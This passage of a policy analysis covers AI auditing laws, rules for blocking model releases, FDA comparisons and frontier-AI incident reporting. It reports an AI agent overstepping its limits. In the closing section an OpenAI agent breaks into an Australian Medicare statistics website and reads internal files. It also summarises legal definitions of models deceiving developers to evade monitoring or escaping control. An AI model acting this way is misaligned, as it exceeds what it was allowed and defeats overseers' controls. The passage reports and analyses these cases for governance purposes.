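California, by contrast, is building a system to approve auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028, along with procedures for suspending them. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest. The company under assessment may pay the organisation at market rates, again provided that the fee doesn't depend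 on the result. The law gives the organisation no right of access, so it will see only what its contract with the developer allows.

A developer might volunteer for an audit because a court can consider it as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from the developer's model. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law does not include the commission.

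AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day, regulates the auditors' conduct. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may audit compliance with Californian AI law from 1 January 2029. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. Auditors must not have interests or relationships that would impair their independence.

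Legislators weakened one of the rules before passing the bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Financial auditors of American public companies have faced a stricter rule since 2002. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer or takes a similar post, the audit firm generally cannot audit that company for a year.

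A developer hiring its first auditor under the Illinois law in 2028 could choose a firm that no state has examined, and California's register may not open until 2029.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would set two tasks for outside reviewers. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, that organisation would judge whether the framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Its assessment would be continuous and include models that only the company's staff use.

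Review by a verification organisation improves on a compliance audit because the reviewer can object to the company's rules. It also gives a private organisation an unusually large responsibility. Unlike a financial auditor, who applies accounting standards that someone else wrote, a verification organisation would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, or at least what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable.

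Under the July text, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the organisations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report every year on whether there were enough of them, whether new ones could enter the market, and whether they were independent. The developer would still choose among the licensed organisations.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, hoped for a committee hearing in November. The present Congress ends on 3 January, and members would have to reintroduce the bill in the next one if it has not passed by then. Saxena also quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, saying that third-party auditing already has support from both the large developers and safety advocates.

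Anthropic's draft bill would have outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each developer and its models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. That duty matters because a private auditor normally reports to the client, who may want to delay disclosing a bad finding. Registration alone wouldn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient registered evaluator.

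### The deadline of 31 December 2026

None of these laws or bills will have produced an audit by the end of the year, but the six signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire an auditor each by 31 December. They are also to form their internal safety teams by then, as CNA reported. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law.

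The other deadlines come later. The companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "aim to" have a committee of independent directors review compliance by the same day. An auditor hired in December will start work before the company has settled the standards to check. This may be useful if the auditor can point out gaps early, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging partly their own advice.

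In an interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that it must make sure the commitments lead to action. The task force could start by asking each company for its contract with its auditor. The contract would show what the auditor may see, who the auditor may speak to, and who can end the work early.

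| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Access | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | A central fund | Emissions measurements at the plant | Engineers who repeat some measurements |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | A right to all materials reasonably needed, under the company's security rules | No licence and no repeat audits |
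| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | The Government Operations Agency |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer | Continuous assessment, including internal use | The Commerce Department, with yearly GAO reports on the market |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | Whatever the company allows | Nobody outside the company |

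Checking auditors is itself a large job. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. In 2023 its inspectors found significant deficiencies in about 46 per cent of the audits they examined. They concentrate on risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. But these deficiencies occurred in an old profession with exams, detailed standards and a regulator that reads its working papers, none of which AI auditors have yet.

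### Whether enough qualified auditors exist

Annual audits need few people. If auditing each of the six companies in the accord took ten technical specialists three months, the work would equal 15 people working for a year. Continuous assessment of the kind in the FRONTIER Act would take 60 people if each company needed ten full-time.

Finding even 60 suitable people may be hard. They have to understand how developers train and monitor frontier models, which usually means having worked for a developer. They can't keep shares in the company they audit, and a developer can offer them far more money than an audit firm can. Large accounting firms know how to check whether a company followed a procedure but have little experience testing models for dangerous capabilities. Specialist groups such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, have that experience but are small. They also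 test models for developers before release, so in an audit they might have to judge their own tests.

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows another way auditors can depend on AI companies. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The model belonged to the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's help made the investigation possible, and there is no sign that it influenced the findings. But an auditor who needs that much free access from a company will find it hard to risk annoying that company. A law could require developers to provide such access to any qualified auditor, so that auditors wouldn't have to rely on favours.

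Opponents of registration argue that it is too early to decide who is qualified. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because nobody had agreed on objective standards for judging AI auditors, Citizen Portal reported. She expected a register without standards to produce audits of uneven quality that people would distrust. This is a fair criticism, and the bill partly addresses it by delaying the register until 2029. But standards usually come from people doing audits and comparing their mistakes, so they might never develop if every state waited for them.

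A shortage of auditors can also stop products that the law permits. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes a hypothetical regime in which only three firms qualify as auditors and the wait for an appointment is nine months. OpenAI could book audits ahead through a long contract, while a smaller competitor would have to wait. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem at first by limiting licensed verification to the largest developers. Congress could learn from the yearly GAO report if waits were getting longer.

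Better records would let a small number of auditors do more. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. An auditor who arrives in December can't reconstruct why staff cancelled a test in March if nobody wrote down the reason.

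### A competitive market in regulators

Some supporters of private verification want it to replace much of the detailed rule-writing that a government agency would normally do. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Under their proposal, the government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can show how they would achieve it. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcome.

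Private regulators are attractive because they could replace an outdated test in a week, while a legislature may need years, and they would have a commercial reason to do it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, praises the federal FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organisations without writing one testing method into the law. Fathom has a stake in the idea's success, since the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the source of the Californian bill. Fathom also wants the federal bill to give the government more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent, so it doesn't expect the market to be enough on its own.

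Critics worry that the private regulators would compete by being lenient, and their standard example is credit rating agencies. The agencies competed for the business of banks that issued mortgage securities, and the banks could take a deal to whichever agency gave the best rating. A national commission on the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Investors lost a great deal of money, but they found out within a few years which ratings had been wrong.

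The government might not find out that a private regulator is careless before an AI catastrophe happens. If a careless regulator has five clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that none of them causes one in five years is 0.99<sup>25</sup>, or about 78 per cent. For a careful competitor with five clients that each have a 0.1 per cent chance, it is about 98 per cent. Both regulators would therefore usually have perfect records, and the careless one would probably be cheaper.

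The government could judge the regulators by other evidence, such as smaller incidents or how often repeat tests contradict their findings. It could also give them a model with a known hidden flaw and see which of them find it. But officials would need considerable technical skill to run these checks, and a market in regulators was supposed to spare the government from needing that skill.

The small number of frontier developers weakens the case further. A new private regulator would have perhaps half a dozen possible clients, and losing one could ruin it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. Josh Gottheimer, the House Democrat who criticised the Super Intelligence Force, wants compulsory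 government review of the most advanced models and has said that outside audits alone are not enough.

A government agency would face the same shortage of specialists, and it can't match private salaries as easily. A state could instead keep private auditors but not let developers choose them. It would collect a fee from each developer, assign auditors by lottery after excluding those with a conflict of interest, and pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. The lottery would be quick to run with only half a dozen developers. The companies that support outside audits haven't proposed this arrangement, perhaps because they would lose the right to dismiss an auditor they disliked.

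## The release decision, its deadlines and its errors

Testers and auditors can tell a government what a model might do, but someone has to decide whether the developer may release it. A law on release decisions has to name the person who decides, set a standard of evidence, fix a deadline and say what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. American legislators and companies have proposed very different rules.

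### Who could block a model

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime for advanced models, and the government would rely on private verification organisations to assess them. Hashim and colleagues think the licensing would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The White House would dispute that, because it denies that developers need its permission.

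The SAFE AI Act is a draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Embedded government evaluators would test each model before employees or the public could use it. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models gain new capabilities. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the law passed. Most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers may have replaced their best models several times.

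The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to developers. Under the version introduced in July, a developer could release a model without asking the government. The secretary could suspend the model only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes two kinds of order. The secretary could issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence that would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only with a new finding.

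Under the July version of the bill, the secretary could block a model only if the danger was imminent, even if a verification organisation concluded that the model's catastrophic risk outweighed its expected benefits. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill and kept a blocking power. But she had published only a summary by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), so the final deadlines may differ from those in July.

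Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to examine whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30 if necessary. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

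Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts points out that no recently disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. The threshold could still be right, since the law concerns future harm, but a judge would have no precedent to go by. Anthropic's framework from June was closer to aviation regulation, with a testing regime under which the government could block or reverse releases that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

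OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models once the centre had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI did not finish the evaluation in time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far an outline rather than a bill, would go furthest. High-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before release. Companies would also need permission to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones a charter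 from a new federal authority. Having Congress vote on whether a company such as OpenAI may operate would be a poorly targeted way to deal with one dangerous model, and politicians could use the vote to punish a company they disliked.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, usually beginning with a request for information. The Commission has to give the legal basis and purpose of the request, list the information it wants and set a deadline. If the answer isn't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

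| Law or proposal | Who can stop a release | Standard | Deadline for the reviewer | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | The developer needs approval | None reported | The developer waits, unless the bill provides otherwise |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce secretary | Federal safety standards, or unacceptable danger | None reported | Not reported |
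| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | None before release, but orders expire after 45 or 90 days | The developer can release the model, or resume when an order expires |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Serious cyber or weapons risks | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer can release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | None before release | The developer can release the model |
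| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody in government | CAISI only makes recommendations | To be set by statute | The developer can release the model |
| Jayapal's charter plan | A federal authority | The developer must demonstrate safety | None reported | The developer waits, unless the law provides otherwise |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, after release | Restriction must be "necessary and appropriate" | None before release | The model stays on the market |

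### Releasing a dangerous model or holding back a safe one

An official reviewing a model for release can err by approving a dangerous one, which may then cause a disaster, or by holding back a safe one that people could have used. Stricter rules usually prevent more disasters but also hold back more safe models.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it will cause $50 billion in harm. A delay would prevent the harm because the developer would use the time to fix the fault, but it would cost $1 billion in lost sales and benefits to users, even if the model was safe.

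Without more evidence, the expected harm from release is

0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion.

This is exactly what the delay would cost, so the official might as well toss a coin. Now suppose there is a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. In 1,000 such cases, the results would look like this:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 4 | 16 | 20 |
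| Safe models | 882 | 98 | 980 |
| Total | 886 | 114 | 1,000 |

Of the 886 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, or about 0.45 per cent. The expected harm from releasing a model that passes is therefore about $226 million, much less than the cost of delay. Of the 114 that fail, 16 are dangerous, or about 14 per cent, so the expected harm from releasing a model that fails is about $7 billion. The official should therefore release a model that passes and delay one that fails.

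If the official follows the test result, the average cost per model falls from $1 billion to about $314 million. Each test is therefore worth buying at any price below about $686 million, which is far more than any testing centre is likely to charge.

But 98 of the 114 models that the official held back were safe, and four of the models the official released were dangerous. Developers could truthfully complain that the government was wrong in 86 per cent of its refusals, even though each refusal was sensible given what the official knew.

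The decision in this example also depends heavily on the standard of proof. If the law let officials block a model only when it was more likely than not to be dangerous, they would have to release one that failed the test, because its risk is only 14 per cent. Failing a second, equally accurate test would raise the risk to about 57 per cent if the two tests' errors were unrelated. The real figure would probably be lower, because AI tests often share a weakness. A court that required near-certainty would almost never stop a model in time.

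None of the American proposals gives a number for the probability of harm. Words such as "foreseeable" and "imminent" could mean 1 per cent to one judge and 50 per cent to another. A statute could instead tell officials to compare the probability and size of the harm with the losses caused by waiting. They would still have to guess some of the numbers, but critics could see and challenge the guesses.

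The best decision depends on the stakes. If the possible harm were $500 billion, delay would be worthwhile whenever the risk exceeded 0.2 per cent, so the official should delay even a model that passed the test. Only a test that caught more than about 91 per cent of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, would justify release. If the harm stayed at $50 billion but delay cost $8 billion, perhaps because hospitals urgently needed the model, the official should release it even if it failed the test.

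### How the FDA decides on a medicine

The FDA reviews medicines as well as devices, and it has dealt with both errors for decades. Its review of a new drug has five main steps:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for testing it on people. It may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.
2. The company runs trials in three phases, usually with dozens of people, then hundreds, then up to several thousand.
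3. It submits an application with the results. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check whether the application is complete enough to review.
4. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and other FDA specialists examine the evidence and often reanalyse the raw data. Inspectors may visit factories and trial sites, and the agency can consult an outside advisory committee.
5. The FDA approves the drug or sends a letter explaining what is wrong. The company can then do more work and apply again.

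The FDA aims to decide on 90 per cent of applications for drugs with a new active ingredient within ten months of the 60-day check, or within six months if the drug could be a major improvement on existing treatments. If it misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market.

The FDA therefore uses opposite default rules at different stages. If it does not respond, a company may start a small trial, in which doctors watch every volunteer, but may not sell the drug to millions of people. An AI law could similarly let a developer give a model to a few vetted testers if the review body does not respond within a short period, but require a decision before general release.

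Until 1962, a company could also start selling a new drug in the United States if the FDA did not object within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, thought the safety evidence was too weak. She and her colleagues repeatedly asked for more, and the review period restarted with each incomplete application. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States, mostly through samples that the company had given to doctors.

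Congress changed the rule that year to require companies to get the FDA's active approval. Kelsey had succeeded only because she could keep restarting the review period for about 18 months. Under the American AI Security Act, an official with similar doubts about a model might have only 60 days. The bill should at least pause the review period while a developer's answers are incomplete.

Stricter review of medicines can also keep useful drugs from reaching patients. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Other researchers answered that the decline had started earlier and that some other countries had also seen fewer new drugs. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can count the useful medicines that companies never developed.

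### Approvals just before a deadline

By the late 1980s, American patients often waited more than two years for the FDA to review a new drug. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return the FDA accepted deadlines, and reviews became much faster.

In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, studied how the deadlines had affected the FDA's decisions. Approvals had begun to cluster in the last weeks before a deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The last-minute approvals were also more likely to receive a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

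Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so this estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8 times the odds. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that, after correcting these, they found no statistically significant link. Carpenter and his colleagues reanalysed the data and defended their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter published a larger analysis with other co-authors, which again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

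Rushed reviewers may miss problems or leave too little time to discuss them. But the drugs the FDA approves just before a deadline may also be harder cases, which would have caused more problems however long reviewers had taken. The FDA can also meet a deadline by refusing the drug, so the deadline doesn't force it to approve.

Faster reviews have probably helped patients overall, since some patients die while waiting for a drug. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the 1992 law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by making drugs available sooner. Even on very pessimistic assumptions, they estimated that drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. These estimates depend heavily on how much good the new drugs did.

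Officials may care more about one error than the other. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, journalists can find the victims' families. When it delays a good drug, nobody can usually tell which patients would have lived. An AI regulator would have the same reason to be overcautious, but presidents and companies who fear losing a race with China would also push it to approve models quickly, and nobody knows which pressure would be stronger.

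### What should happen when an AI reviewer is late

A rule that lets the developer release a model if the review isn't finished in time, as in Gottheimer's bill and OpenAI's blueprint, protects companies from slow officials. It also makes the strength of the review depend on the reviewer's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of OpenAI's plan, under which CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI could complete 12 reviews a year and developers submitted 20 models, eight could reach the public without a finished evaluation. A president who disliked the law could weaken it by cutting CAISI's budget, without asking Congress to repeal it.

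The developer also has less reason to cooperate if delay works in its favor. It could answer questions slowly, or submit 50,000 pages of records in the last week. The law can prevent some of this by starting the review period only once the reviewer has a complete file and a working copy of the model.

If the developer must wait for a decision before releasing its model, it will send its documents promptly and may even lobby for a larger review staff, as drug companies did when they agreed to pay review fees. But an official who is afraid to decide can simply do nothing, and a small company may run out of money while it waits.

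A missed deadline may itself be a warning. Dangerous models probably produce more strange results, which take longer to investigate. In the earlier example, suppose that reviewers are late with 40 per cent of dangerous models but only 10 per cent of safe ones. The risk for a late model, if nothing else is known about it, is then

(0.02 × 0.4) / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.1) = about 7.5 per cent.

The expected harm from releasing the model would be about $3.8 billion, almost four times the cost of delay. If reviews were late only because half the staff had left, the risk would still be 2 per cent and this reason for holding the model back would not apply.

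A law could require reviewers to do a quick first check, perhaps within ten days. If they found no specific concern, the developer could release the model at the deadline for the full review, even without a final decision. If they found one and stated it in a written notice, the model would have to wait for the decision. Officials could misuse this rule by inventing a concern in every case, so a senior official should sign the notice and the developer should be able to challenge it. Open-weight models should probably always wait for a decision, since nobody can recall the copies.

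The developer would also need a remedy against endless delay. American courts can order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed a decision, although that often takes months. English planning law has a simpler remedy. If a local council misses its deadline on a building application, the builder can appeal to a national inspectorate, which decides in the council's place. A second panel of AI reviewers could take over a late case, which would give the developer an answer without assuming that the model is safe.

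### Whether AI needs its own FDA

In 2024 Carpenter and the researcher Carson Ezell published *An FDA for AI?*, a study of approval regulation for frontier models. By approval regulation they mean a system in which a company has to run specified experiments and the government decides from the results whether to license the product. They warned that a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI badly, for four reasons:

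- **The product is hard to define.** A drug has a fixed chemical formula and dose. A developer can change a model every week, and a customer can give it new tools or train it further.
- **The risks are hard to estimate.** Drug trials can show how often a side effect occurs. Experts on AI disagree about which catastrophes are possible at all, so they may not know what to measure.
- **The harm can spread.** A bad drug mainly hurts people who take it. An AI model can hurt people who have never used it, for example if it spreads a computer virus.
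- **Many people share responsibility.** One company may train a model, a second may adapt it, and a third may connect it to a bank's computers.

Carpenter has spent much of his career studying the FDA and is not hostile to approval regulation in general. He and Ezell thought that governments could learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and that better tests might solve some of these problems.

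Supporters of licensing can answer several of the objections. A licence could cover a particular model file together with its safeguards and permitted tools, and the law could require a new review when any of them changed substantially. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the state could still review the original developers even though many others use the models later. The danger to bystanders is arguably a reason for more control before release, since they never chose the risk.

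Uncertainty about the harm is the hardest objection to answer. A regulator can't ask for a trial that measures the frequency of an event nobody has seen. It can still require tests for particular abilities, such as breaking into a hospital's network, and a safety case for the rest. But such approval would provide much less information about a model than approval of a medicine provides about the medicine. Officials would have to make this clear, or users would trust the approval too much.

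Licensing may also protect the companies that already lead the industry. When Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, critics suspected him of wanting to keep competitors out. The costs would certainly be harder for small companies to bear. A $20 million review would cost 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that start-ups reach just as they enter the frontier market. The harm to small companies would depend on the threshold for review and on who paid for it.

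The institute also worries about regulators who can easily revise their own standards, because the companies with the most technical knowledge can influence them all the time. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version. This takes longer, but it gives small companies and outside experts a chance to object.

A legislature can reduce the financial burden by basing fees on revenue. The FDA normally waives the fee for a small company's first drug application, and small biotechnology companies still discover many new medicines. But they often sell or license those medicines to large companies, which have the money for late-stage trials and experience with regulators. AI start-ups might do the same, which would keep them in business but leave the same few companies in control of the market.

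Competition can also be unfair without a licensing law. Under the current voluntary framework, the largest American developers received a private briefing that smaller ones did not. A public law with the same test and deadline for everyone could treat newcomers better than an unpublished arrangement does.

The case for requiring approval is strongest where a mistake would be very large and hard to reverse, such as the open release of a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks. For a modest update to a model that stays on the developer's servers, a power to block would probably be enough, if officials heard about the update in time to use it.

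### Written reasons, appeals and secret evidence

A developer can't fix a model without knowing what is wrong with it. The letter that took Anthropic's models off the market in June did not describe the danger in any detail. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to state the basis for each order, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Once the developer met the conditions or the danger passed, the secretary would have to withdraw the order.

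Published reasons are also useful when a regulator approves a product. The FDA publishes its reviewers' reports on new drugs it has approved, and in 2025 it started to publish many of its refusal letters. Outside scientists can use these documents to check how the agency weighed the evidence. An AI regulator could publish similar documents after removing details that would help an attacker.

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer ask for a fast hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington, and then to the appeals court there. The model could be off the market while the case continues. Anthropic's draft would require a judge to approve an order first, which protects the company more but takes longer in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order, with its 45-day limit,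 seems a better compromise, because a company can recover from a few lost weeks more easily than the public can from an attack on the power grid.

In September senators were also discussing a role for the courts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft combined a power to block models with a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable precautions. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test a company's products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026). The company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and it was unclear what would count as "reasonable".

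American judges ask whether an agency followed the law, considered the important evidence and gave a rational explanation. They don't usually repeat its scientific work, so a careful official will win most cases, even when the judge might have decided differently. National security decisions can be harder to challenge. The export-control statute that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic exempts most decisions under it from ordinary court review, although a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

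The evidence against a model may be classified. It could come from a spy, or from a secret test that would lose its value if the questions became public. If the judge sees the evidence but the developer doesn't, the developer may be unable to point out a simple mistake, such as a test that used the wrong version of the model.

This issue has come up in two American court cases. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up several wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond, but that the company had no right to see the classified evidence. In the case over the law that threatened to ban TikTok, the government submitted secret evidence to the judges alone. The Supreme Court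 upheld the law in January 2025 without relying on that evidence.

In some cases that involve secret evidence, Britain uses special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance. They see the evidence and argue on behalf of the person who isn't allowed to see it. After seeing it, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission, so they may not learn of an innocent explanation. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, had to be told enough of the case against them to give their advocate effective instructions.

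AI cases may be easier in one respect, because much of the evidence will come from the developer's own model. The government could show the developer what the model did in a failed test while keeping the other questions secret. One of the developer's engineers with a security clearance could inspect the test setup, and an independent expert could rerun the test for the judge. If officials learned of the danger from a foreign agent, they could give the developer a summary that didn't identify the source. The judge would still read the full evidence to check that the summary was fair.

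These appeals would protect a developer whose model the government had wrongly blocked, but people who thought the government had wrongly allowed a release would have far fewer options. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out doctors' challenge to the FDA's relaxed rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors could not show that the rules had injured them. A person who fears a future AI disaster would find it even harder to show an injury. If only developers can go to court, officials who want to avoid lawsuits have a reason to approve doubtful models. Congress could offset this incentive by letting state attorneys general challenge a release, with a short time limit so that the developer is not left uncertain for long.

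## Incidents, model changes and withdrawal after release

Within a few months of a state review body approving a model, the developer may have retrained it, connected it to customers' email or let it work unattended for days at a time. Users may also have found abilities that no tester looked for. Neilon (2024) notes in *From Crisis to Control* that people have drawn new abilities out of released models with better prompts, unexpected uses and "scaffolding" (software built around a model).

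Rare failures are another reason to keep monitoring a model after release. If a model does something harmful once in a million tasks, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, the failure will happen about 100 times a day. Officials can learn about such failures only if someone reports them.

### What the reporting laws cover

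The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
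- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are confidential, but the office must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, although the law's penalties apply only to large ones.

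New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended it, uses the same four definitions but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. The legal commentary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's law.

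The EU has separate incident-reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, under Article 73 of the AI Act, and for general-purpose models with systemic risk, under Article 55, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. The Code of Practice details the duties for general-purpose models. Developers that have signed it must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The two-day deadline applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to trigger it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

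### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for the company's staff. After trying and failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

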